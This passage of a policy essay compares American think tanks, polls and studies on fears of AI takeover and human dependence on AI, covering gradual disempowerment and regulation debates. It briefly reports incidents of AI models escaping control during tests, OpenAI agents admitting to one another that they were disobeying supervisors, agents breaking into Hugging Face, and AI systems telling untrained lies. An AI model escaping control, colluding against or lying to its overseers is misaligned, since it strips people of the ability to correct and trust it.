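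*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) is an essay by a pollster, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. It opens with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments, a clear example of a decision passing from a skilled person to a machine. Most of the essay, however, is about workers who fear that AI is shifting power to employers, and business owners who fear that competitors will profit from their data. Among the owners and executives surveyed, 86% thought full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority.

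Control in this sense mostly means ownership and bargaining power. A worker who used AI for every task and kept the profits would have much of what the foundation asks for, even if their own skills had deteriorated.

### Whose agency?

People on the left and right both say they want to protect human agency, roughly the ability to direct one's own life. Their disagreements about it follow party lines less closely than the labels suggest.

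The Foundation for American Innovation wants individuals and firms to feel that they are "in the driver's seat". Willoughby and colleagues warn that this feeling can be false, because a company may be steering users who believe they are in charge. The Center for Humane Technology is closer to the Institute for Family Studies on this point than the Foundation for American Innovation is. But Angelus News reported that the foundation and the institute both sponsored *A Future for the Family*, along with the Heritage Foundation and the Ethics and Public Policy Center.

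Some on the right also worry about economic agency. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who says, as a labor union might, that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth".

They disagree more sharply about what people should use their agency for. Bailey and Toscano want Americans to refuse AI romance collectively, for the sake of marriage and children. The Vatican holds that human freedom comes from God and that people should use it to serve others. The Center for Humane Technology argues from psychological wellbeing. If a company built a companion that challenged its users, encouraged them to see friends and never tried to keep them online, some of the center's complaints would lose their force. Bailey and Toscano would presumably still object, since a person and a machine can't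 have children together.

These differences haven't prevented cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) condemns a "race to replace" people, first as creators, caregivers and companions, and later in most jobs and decision-making roles. The institute is better known for campaigning against superintelligence, but its declaration combines all three strands of the dependence argument. Steve Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups backed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One of its five themes, "human agency and liberty", is broad enough for these supporters to interpret differently.

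### Gradual disempowerment

Most of these groups fear that people will live worse lives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could also permanently lose control of its future, even without a hostile AI.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. The researchers think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that didn't depend on them.

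In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would ordinary people's influence over what companies produce.

Governments might change in a similar way. Some states live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It might also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order, with machines that don't. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation however much they harmed people.

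Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one of these systems to spread to the others, which could keep people from using one to repair another. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but it would then no longer depend on its citizens, who would rely on it for their living.

Some people who put dependence first distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while their share of influence shrinks, and prosperity could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. At the extreme, humanity could die out.

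The theory joins the two fears by arguing that something like dependence could lead to the same outcome as a takeover. This might happen even if each AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so making individual systems obedient, the main technical goal of people who fear a takeover, wouldn't be enough to prevent it. The theory also changes what dependence means, because the greater danger is that institutions stop needing people, rather than that people come to need AI too much. Someone who kept all their skills and friendships would still lose influence if a machine did their job more cheaply, and using chatbots less would do little to protect them.

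Estimates of how likely this is rest on judgment. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That is one person's estimate, and there is no comparable case to check it against. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions may survive such a change. Still, Norway taxes its citizens heavily, and an economy run by AI would be a harder test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A financial crash or a political revolt could interrupt this process before the loss became permanent.

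### Policies that follow

The most concrete proposals concern children. The Institute for Family Studies has polled voters on banning sexual chatbots for minors and on letting families sue companies whose products harm a child. It also opposes preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws and stop states from adopting such rules themselves.

The institute has also tested the idea of a "duty of loyalty", a legal requirement that a chatbot serve its user's best interests. This would reach further than an age limit, which leaves the product unchanged for adults. A companion that encouraged compulsive use would presumably violate the duty whatever the user's age. Courts would have to decide what a user's best interests are, which would raise the disagreements about agency again.

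The Daily Signal reported that people at the Heritage Foundation, the Ethics and Public Policy Center and the left-of-center group Issue One signed a declaration on AI products and children. The declaration calls on companies to test future products extensively with minors before releasing them. This is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on AI companions for children, since companies could hardly test a product on children who are legally barred from using it.

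The Vatican recommends that AI in schools support the relationship between teacher and student, that people always disclose its use, and that lessons on AI promote critical thinking. Toscano and Stone compared support for AI rules with support for a more familiar measure, banning smartphones for the whole school day. A phone ban can protect students' time with classmates, but it doesn't stop them from using a chatbot to write their homework at night.

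The Vatican's rule on medical treatment amounts to a right to a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues would similarly require human oversight of critical decisions. They would also restrict AI systems from owning assets and tax AI revenue, partly to subsidize human participation in important industries. Under their theory, however, an oversight rule could become weak, because a politician might formally decide which law to pass while relying on AI to recommend it, draft it and explain existing law. To prevent this, the person in charge would need enough skill and time to disagree with the AI.

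Kulveit and colleagues describe limits on AI's influence as mostly "stopgaps". They argue that the more money a rule costs companies, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that countries that adopt such limits may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues want research into measuring and strengthening human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping its decline.

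### Earlier alarms about technology

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier automation because it could also take over the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. They acknowledge that automation has alarmed people before, and that most people found other work and became better off after machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. They reply that those machines either made people more efficient or replaced them in narrow tasks, which left more complex work for people to move into. A calculator does the sum, for example, but a person has to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

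This is a serious reply about jobs and political influence, and it becomes stronger as AI grows more capable. It is less convincing about everyday skills. Many people who rely on calculators have probably become worse at mental arithmetic, and few seem to regret it. Critics therefore have to show both that AI weakens a skill and that the skill is worth keeping when a machine is available. The second is easier to show for judging an argument than for formatting a report.

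People who put dependence first argue that relationships with AI differ from attachments to earlier media because AI can respond. People have long grown attached to characters in novels and on television, but those characters didn't remember them or ask about their day. It is reasonable to expect stronger attachments to something that does, though this doesn't show that most of them will be harmful.

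The objection also assumes that earlier alarms were mistaken, and some weren't. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies learned about online radicalization and social media addiction slowly and painfully. Willoughby and colleagues cite two decades of research linking regular pornography use to unrealistic expectations of real partners. Bailey and Toscano nevertheless take hope from that example, because the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in June 2025, long after such sites had become common. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that people could respond as late to AI, because they expect it to weaken the democratic institutions that would have to act.

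## The case that neither fear should come first

A person can accept that AI is dangerous and still think that neither takeover nor dependence should be the first concern. Some critics worry more about the companies and governments that control AI. Others worry more about what regulators would do to AI, or think the outcome depends mainly on how well institutions adapt.

### The people who own and use AI

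The AI Now Institute, a research group on the left that studies the power of technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that people should spend less time asking whether ChatGPT is useful and more asking whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. It says AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". Employers use it to monitor workers and set the pace of their jobs. Sellers use personal data to decide what each customer will pay for groceries, a taxi ride or an apartment. Banks, employers and the criminal justice system have made automated decisions about people for more than a decade, often without their knowledge.

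Fear of misuse covers only some of AI Now's objections. AI Now objects to an immigration agency using AI to violate people's rights, which is misuse, but it also objects to an employer replacing staff with software, which may be legal.

AI Now also argues that competition won't solve the problem. New AI companies need computing power, data and a way to reach customers, and a few large firms control all three. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. When the Justice Department sought to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. AI Now takes this offer as a sign that even a leading AI company needs the large firms' infrastructure.

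On this view, talk of superhuman AI mostly helps the companies. AI Now calls artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, "the argument to end all arguments", because a future that seems inevitable leaves little to debate. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the left-wing outlet The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and military AI while executives get rich. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to established methods of risk assessment. Her colleague Boyan Milanov blames AI companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. If he is right, an escaped AI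 agent would be evidence of negligence as much as of a machine with dangerous goals.

AI Now disagrees with the dependence argument mostly over who chooses whether AI is used. It says that employers pressure software engineers to use AI coding tools, and that this undercuts the engineers' skills. These engineers can't protect their skills by deciding to use AI less. Someone denied a loan by a hidden AI system may never have relied on AI.

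Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) answers the charge that extinction warnings are a distraction. He points out that several company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

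Alexander's evidence about motives is good evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. But the more careful version of AI Now's complaint is about effects, and even a sincere warning can be convenient for the person giving it and crowd out other subjects.

People who put gradual disempowerment first could instead answer AI Now that if Microsoft and Google were each split into five companies, all ten might replace their workers with AI, and ordinary people would still lose influence. AI Now would probably say that organized workers could stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose much of their bargaining power once employers no longer need them.

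Anger at technology companies also combines easily with fear of AI takeover. In a statement on his proposed ban, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that "Big Tech companies are losing control of the technology they are developing". He blames the same companies that AI Now does, but he believes the companies' own warnings.

Some conservatives also consider people the more urgent danger. PJ Media's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Pause* (2025) tells readers not to worry about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. It presents bad actors as a much greater concern, along with "overzealous tech lords" whose companies were putting $200 million into the 2026 midterm elections. It calls for monitoring and guardrails but rejects a pause on data centers. This ranking has some public support, since only a third of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about autonomous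 agents than about humans using AI to do harm.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a large conservative think tank, expects AI to "supercharge both the good and bad of the digital world". It worries most about children, because algorithms can feed them addictive content and pornography and undermine healthy habits and relationships. This concern is close to the fear of dependence on AI, so Heritage and AI Now can both blame technology companies, but for different harms.

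AI Now calls its policy agenda "zero trust". It wants firm bans on the most harmful uses of AI and rules for every stage of an AI system's life, and it wants to stop companies from evaluating their own products. It also favors breaking up large firms, and considers worker organizing the clearest way to protect people and institutions. In October 2026 it co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium.

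Parts of AI Now's 2025 report are out of date. It emphasized how often AI systems failed at basic tasks, and those systems have improved greatly since. But the report also said that its argument held "whether or not the technology even works well", which seems right, because software that monitors workers accurately gives an employer more power over them than software that doesn't.

### Too much regulation, or losing to China

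Libertarians and many business-minded conservatives think measures to prevent the feared harms of AI would do more damage than the harms themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published several versions of this argument. The most detailed is Londoño (2026), *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause, citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control during tests, as well as a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses.

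Londoño replies to each example. He blames the testers, not the models, for the Anthropic and Meta incidents, because the testers had accidentally given the models internet access. That let the models reach real computer systems, which Anthropic's model treated as part of the exercise. He accepts that the OpenAI incident is a stronger case, and compares the model to a cursed monkey's paw, which grants a wish in a way the wisher never foresaw. Even so, he thinks defenders learned from it about a weakness that human attackers could have found with less capable models and more labor, and that defenders would lose their lead in a pause. The Stanford viruses infect bacteria, including ones that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they could help treat infections that drugs no longer cure.

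The monkey's paw comparison is an odd way to reassure people, because a system that follows its instructions in ways nobody wanted is much of what people who fear a takeover have in mind. It also fits poorly with Axios' account, in which OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Blaming human error isn't very comforting either, because testers will make more mistakes, and the consequences of each one will grow as models become more capable.

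Londoño is more persuasive about the downsides of a pause. After Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a pro-innovation think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families, though he agreed that advanced AI "presents real questions". On Reason's *Neil Chilson* page, Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, more bluntly calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, an "extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

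Two days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Cato published a reply by Huddleston (2026), *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. Huddleston thinks better solutions can balance the risks without shutting down innovation. Later that month, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the journalist Rikki Schlott (2026) described herself as fairly libertarian and suspicious when everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate about an issue".

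That suspicion could apply to dependence as well as takeover. A libertarian has another reason to resist the dependence argument, which often treats choices that adults are happy with as harms. The usual answer is that children can't make such choices freely and companies design some products to encourage compulsive use. This answer is stronger for a 12-year-old with an AI companion than for an adult who lets a chatbot write work emails.

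Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends that companies regulate themselves. His column, *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, begins with failed predictions of the end of the world. These are weak evidence about AI, since a prediction based on the Mayan calendar has no bearing on whether developers can control a machine. Self-regulation is also open to the objection that competition punishes careful companies. Hyden seems aware of this problem, writing that "symbolic consensus is one thing, but acting in unison is another". He still thinks voluntary restrictions are the realistic option while Congress is unlikely to pass the Sanders bill and President Trump opposes new rules.

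Trump has gone further than most of the think tanks. Hyden quotes him as saying of a robot takeover, "The whole thing is a hoax", and writing that only China is happy about opposition to AI and data centers. But Trump also said "we have to be a little careful". Hyden leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the AI industry is telling the truth.

Hyden fears that the Sanders bill would let China "easily surpass us", because Chinese companies would face no such limits. But he also mentions a New York Times report that China's top spy chief sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power. Hyden treats this as a joke about capitalist robots, but it could also be a reason to expect some restraint from Beijing. However, a party worried about its survival might restrict what chatbots say about politics and keep building more powerful models.

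People who fear a takeover usually answer the China objection with international agreements and export controls. AI Now doubts the objection's premise, and argues that companies use the supposed arms race to win public subsidies and avoid scrutiny. This argument resembles its complaint about extinction warnings and has the same limitation, because a claim can benefit AI companies and still be true.

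Many critics of regulation would still accept some rules. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) asks where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule targets that point. It finds the case against broad rules written in advance strong, but takes seriously the risk that highly capable systems will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Stanford methods for designing useful viruses might also help someone design harmful ones.

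A commentary in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026) calls for "narrow, predictable, and capability-based" oversight of the few frontier systems that could threaten national security. This oversight would not cover algorithms used in housing, finance and managing workers, which are much of what AI Now wants to regulate. So a conservative who wants rules for the most powerful models may be closer to Amodei than to AI Now.

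The Trump administration has had similar disagreements. *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, a May 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a retreat from the light-touch approach the White House had outlined only months earlier. Some officials reportedly wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

Some safety policies conflict with innovation more than others. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that many measures against catastrophe would also make products more reliable and address present harms, such as teenage suicides in which AI played a part. LawAI, which researches law and AI, accepts that some safety rules would hinder innovation, but argues that others would add a good deal of safety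 while hindering it little, and that governments should adopt those aggressively. If Ball and LawAI are right, opposition to a pause isn't a reason to oppose every safety law.

In *The AI Future*, Kevin Frazier (2026), also a Cato author, asks for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance", which presumably means modest rules that governments revise as evidence comes in. But revision works only if people survive the mistakes, which is why those who fear a takeover want proof of safety first.

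### Slow institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, and they don't think AI is overhyped. But they expect people and organizations to determine how fast those effects arrive, because a new ability changes little until someone reorganizes work, law or services around it.

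Kapoor and colleagues describe the debate with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects. "Technological determinists" are high on the first and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this group, and were surprised to find some of the industry's strongest critics there too. These critics also think the model's abilities matter most, so they focus on slowing the development of those abilities.

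The opposite group treats existing professions and organizations as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show the difference. A determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A skeptic replies that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. They think the skeptic is right but should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

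The idea grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean minor. They object that both optimists and pessimists tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

Both camps have replies. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI takeover, who says researchers are catching AI systems telling lies they were neither instructed nor trained to tell. If such lies are common, they are a problem for the institutional view, because a hospital or court can hardly adapt to a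 system whose reports it can't trust.

Bottlenecks may also restrain useful AI more than dangerous AI. A hospital has to approve a new diagnostic tool, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this is why they want resilience. They expect capable models to be widely available whatever any one company does, so potential victims need defenses that don't rely on every model behaving well. Their plan also includes alignment, but they consider resilience the most neglected part.

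Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will soon do AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues say AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests use, but they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. In their project's first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers frontier agents had produced. This is evidence against fully automated research, but weaker evidence against Amodei's claim that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, because researchers who choose the questions themselves can still work much faster when AI writes the code.

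The dependence camp's best reply is that if governments and markets stop needing people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues want to reform may lose their reason to listen to the public. A slow pace would make this harder to notice without making it less likely. Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions have been a source of stability, but that was while they depended on human workers and taxpayers.

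Resilience can also be a response to dependence. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that the vast majority of technology experts in a 2026 survey wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience. Most of the experts in the center's *The Essays* were especially concerned that people would outsource their thinking and lose agency. They seem to regard institutional reform as a way to protect the abilities that the dependence camp fears losing.

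It is still unclear what resilience would require. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a nonprofit, STABL, to measure AI's benefits and harms, track its progress on open-ended research and propose institutional reforms. The Future of Life Institute gives more concrete examples, such as decentralized technologies, monitoring for threats and preserving knowledge, but insists that AI must remain a tool. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that discussions of building and aligning AI are detailed and ambitious, while discussions of preparing society rarely go beyond listing things to reimagine. The same criticism will apply to STABL's agenda until it produces reforms that a legislature could pass.

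### Think tanks by leaning, fear and policy

The political labels below are approximate. Several groups hold more than one fear, and the table gives the one they stress most.

| Organization | Leaning | Main fear | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Cross-party | Takeover | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Center for AI Safety | Nonpartisan | Takeover, alongside misuse | Proof of safety before high-risk use |
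| Alliance for Secure AI | Populist right | Takeover, with job loss and harm to children | Keep state AI laws |
| Institute for Family Studies | Conservative | Dependence, especially replaced relationships | Ban sexual chatbots for minors; let families sue |
| Center for Humane Technology | Center to left | Dependence, through exploited attachment | Design that doesn't exploit attachment |
| Heritage Foundation | Conservative | Harm to children, including dependence | Protect children while promoting innovation |
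| Foundation for American Innovation | Right | Loss of control over one's work and data | Ownership and control for users and firms |
| AI Now Institute | Left | Corporate power and misuse | Ban the most harmful uses; break up large firms; organize workers |
| Cato Institute | Libertarian | Overregulation | Better testing; rules that change with the evidence |
| R Street Institute | Free-market right | Overregulation and losing to China | Self-regulation |
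| ITIF | Centrist, pro-innovation | Lost benefits from a ban | No ban on advanced AI |
| STABL | None declared | Institutions that fail to adapt | Resilience and institutional reform |

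## Whether these are two fears or one

Someone answering a survey can fear both AI takeover and dependence on AI, whereas a think tank usually campaigns on one main danger because its staff and attention are limited. If most people fear both, it makes less sense to ask which party or generation holds which fear.

### Which fear is more common

Pew's June 2025 survey is the best evidence of what Americans bring up without being given a list. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 adults from Pew's panel, which is recruited by random sampling of addresses (margin of error ±1.6 points). Of the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, 27% gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as a main reason, and 17% gave concerns about human control of AI. These are about 15% (0.57 × 27%) and 10% (0.57 × 17%) of all adults.

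Pew asked only half the sample this question, so the answers come from 1,515 people. That is enough to trust which reason was more common, because chance would explain a gap of about 4 points between the two shares, and the actual gap is 10. But both shares probably understate how many people would have given these reasons, because Pew didn't ask people who rated the risks as medium or low, and 16% of those it did ask gave no answer.

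"Control" also covers more than takeover. One man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governments. The more detailed categories from Pew Research Center (2025) separate these concerns somewhat. Among people who rated the risks as high, 9% mentioned AI taking over and 8% a lack of control over AI, while 22% said AI makes people "too dependent on AI, think less, or lazy". By this narrower count, about 13% of all adults volunteered a fear of dependence and 5% a fear of takeover.

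Pew also asked people who rated AI's benefits as low to explain why. Of these 421 people, 32% mentioned the erosion of abilities and connections and only 7% mentioned control. Dependence came up more than four times as often as control, compared with less than twice as often when Pew asked about risks. This makes sense, because lost skills are a reason to think AI isn't worth having, while even a very useful AI system could escape control.

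People also say they share far more worries when asked about them than they bring up on their own. In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse because of AI, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. Pew did not ask a matching question about takeover, but YouGov asked about both that month. Three times as many people were very concerned about dependence on technology as about human extinction.

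Dependence doesn't rank first in every survey, however. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, more people expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs (58%) than on education and skill development (40%). In Pew's open-ended answers, far fewer people mentioned job loss (9%) than eroded abilities. The mention of education may have made Annenberg's respondents think of AI as a tutor, since 29% of them expected a positive effect.

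Experts' rankings also change with the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. "Overreliance & unsafe use" came eighth when they picked the three risks that concerned them most over five years, but 20th when they rated severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. But people can also reasonably worry more about a moderate harm they expect than about a worse one they think unlikely, and many may see dependence and takeover that way.

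In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, respondents had to choose between humans misusing AI and AI agents acting autonomously; dependence was not an option. Misuse led by 52% to 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people". The poll shows that more people chose misuse, but it did not measure how much more each of them worries about it.

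The choice also understated worry about human survival. At least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not put autonomous agents first, even if everyone who did was among the 73% who were concerned.

### Do the same people hold both fears?

Many people appear to hold both fears. In June 2025, 82% of Pew's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about people losing the ability to do things on their own, and 43% of YouGov's were at least somewhat concerned about extinction by AI. If both figures are right for the whole country, at least 25% of adults had both concerns (82 + 43 − 100), which is more than half of those concerned about extinction. This minimum is rough because the surveys used different panels.

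Better evidence comes from asking the same people about many dangers. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes such a study. In October 2025, 403 Americans from an online recruitment platform rated 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Every concern correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.48. If answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of people who worried more than average about one danger would also worry more than average about another, compared with half if the two worries were unrelated.

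Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many answers. If pupils who do well in one of 16 school subjects usually do well in the rest, a single number for each pupil, something like general ability, would predict much of their results. In the AI study, a single number for each person's general level of worry accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

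Travis M. presents the factor analysis and the correlations as two pieces of evidence, but they are nearly the same one. If every pair of 16 concerns had a correlation of exactly 0.48, a single dimension would account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 0.51

of the variation, almost exactly what the study found. The other half isn't all made up of distinct fears, either. Some of it is noise from people who hesitate between two answers or would answer differently next week.

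Other surveys also suggest that people who have one concern about AI tend to have others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined eight concerns about AI into one scale with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two of them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. It too combined worries about job loss, voter manipulation, losing control over our lives and an existential threat to humanity into one scale. In Germany, average agreement was 5.05 out of 7 for losing control as AI makes more decisions, and 5.03 for the existential threat. Neither fear appears to dominate there, but the averages don't show whether the same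 people hold both.

### Two kinds of lost control

Clearer Thinking's list included one item close to takeover and two close to dependence. The takeover item, a superintelligence that greatly surpasses people and "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity", ranked 13th. Of the two close to dependence, handing more and more control to AI, with "humans having less agency and less control over decision-making and the future", ranked seventh. Relationships with AI companions ranked 15th, ahead only of the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer.

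Some dependence items ranked above the takeover item and others below it, and many of the differences between neighboring items were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest result was that the top three concerns were all about people misusing AI for misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The list had no item on losing skills, the most common worry in Pew's open-ended answers, so the study can't show whether dependence as a whole worries people more than takeover.

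The items on superintelligence and on ceding control both describe a future in which people no longer decide what happens. They differ mainly in whether an AI system takes power or people gradually give it away. Someone unfamiliar with AI policy research may not find that difference important. Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed the theory of gradual disempowerment, would partly agree, since they think giving power away could end as badly as having it taken.

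About half the participants read a longer description of each concern, and these descriptions blurred the categories further. The superintelligence description first raised the possibility that a single person controlling such a system might control the world, which is misuse, and then the question of whether anyone could control it at all. The description of ceding control included YouTube and TikTok choosing what people watch. Readers of the longer descriptions were on average only 0.14 points more worried on the five-point scale, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps people weren't reacting much to the details of each scenario.

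### Looking for types of worrier

A general level of worry could still hide distinct types of people. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for such types using latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They analyzed 5,255 adults' answers to nine questions from an August 2024 Pew survey. Six questions asked about specific worries, such as job loss, bias and reduced human connection. The other three covered trust in AI, its regulation, and whether people were more excited or concerned.

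| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers about specific worries |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread out, often not too or not at all concerned |

These groups look much more like four levels of the same worry than the "qualitatively distinct" groups Rafe and colleagues describe. None of them worries mainly about human connection and little about everything else. A program that sorted people by height could also produce short, medium and tall groups, without showing that there are three kinds of people. The model's fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most the researchers tried, as it might if they were dividing a continuous scale into smaller ranges. They chose four partly because, with five, one group would have had only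 1.5% of the sample.

The researchers' best evidence for distinct types is that Moderate Skeptics, rather than the most alarmed group, had the least favorable view of AI's driving compared with people's. They attribute this to distrust of AI, but by their own figures, about 46% of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI to make important decisions, compared with 68% of Concerned Pragmatists, who viewed AI drivers more favorably. Something other than the level of worry seems to be involved, but distrust doesn't explain it well.

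In this study, people who worried about losing human connection also tended to have the other five worries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations between that worry and the other five ranged from 0.34 to 0.38, and the associations among those five ranged from 0.33 to 0.45. The study can't rule out a separate group that fears takeover, because Pew didn't ask about takeover in that survey.

Earlier work by Bao and colleagues, which Rafe and colleagues summarize, sorted 2,700 Americans by both the risks and the benefits they saw in AI. Of the five resulting groups, the "negative" group made up a third of the public and the "ambivalent" group 28.5%. The benefits people see in AI may separate them better than which danger they fear. In Pew's 2025 survey, 15% of adults rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. A single scale of worry would group them with people who see no benefit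 in AI.

### Some of the worry may not be about AI

Rafe and colleagues also compared the four groups' views on driving. The most alarmed group rated speeding, drunk driving, phone use at the wheel and other road dangers as more serious than the other groups did, and reported the most road rage. The researchers take this as support for a theory that worldviews shape how people see all sorts of risks. It could also mean that some people worry more than others, or are more willing to tell a pollster that something is a problem.

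Survey format could add to the effect. Clearer Thinking and Pew each asked a series of questions about worries on the same scale, with higher answers always meaning more concern, so someone who tends to choose high answers will appear to have every fear. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw more risks in AI to be less supportive of military AI, but found that they were more supportive. Their explanation is that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but necessary. A similar habit of agreeing with statements could also produce this result, although their analysis controlled for how beneficial people thought AI was, which should have removed some of the habit's effect.

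Worries that tend to occur in the same people also don't necessarily rise and fall together over time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI barely moved, from 51% to 52%. News about one danger may therefore change what people expect from it without making them much more worried about AI in general.

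### Where people want a human to decide

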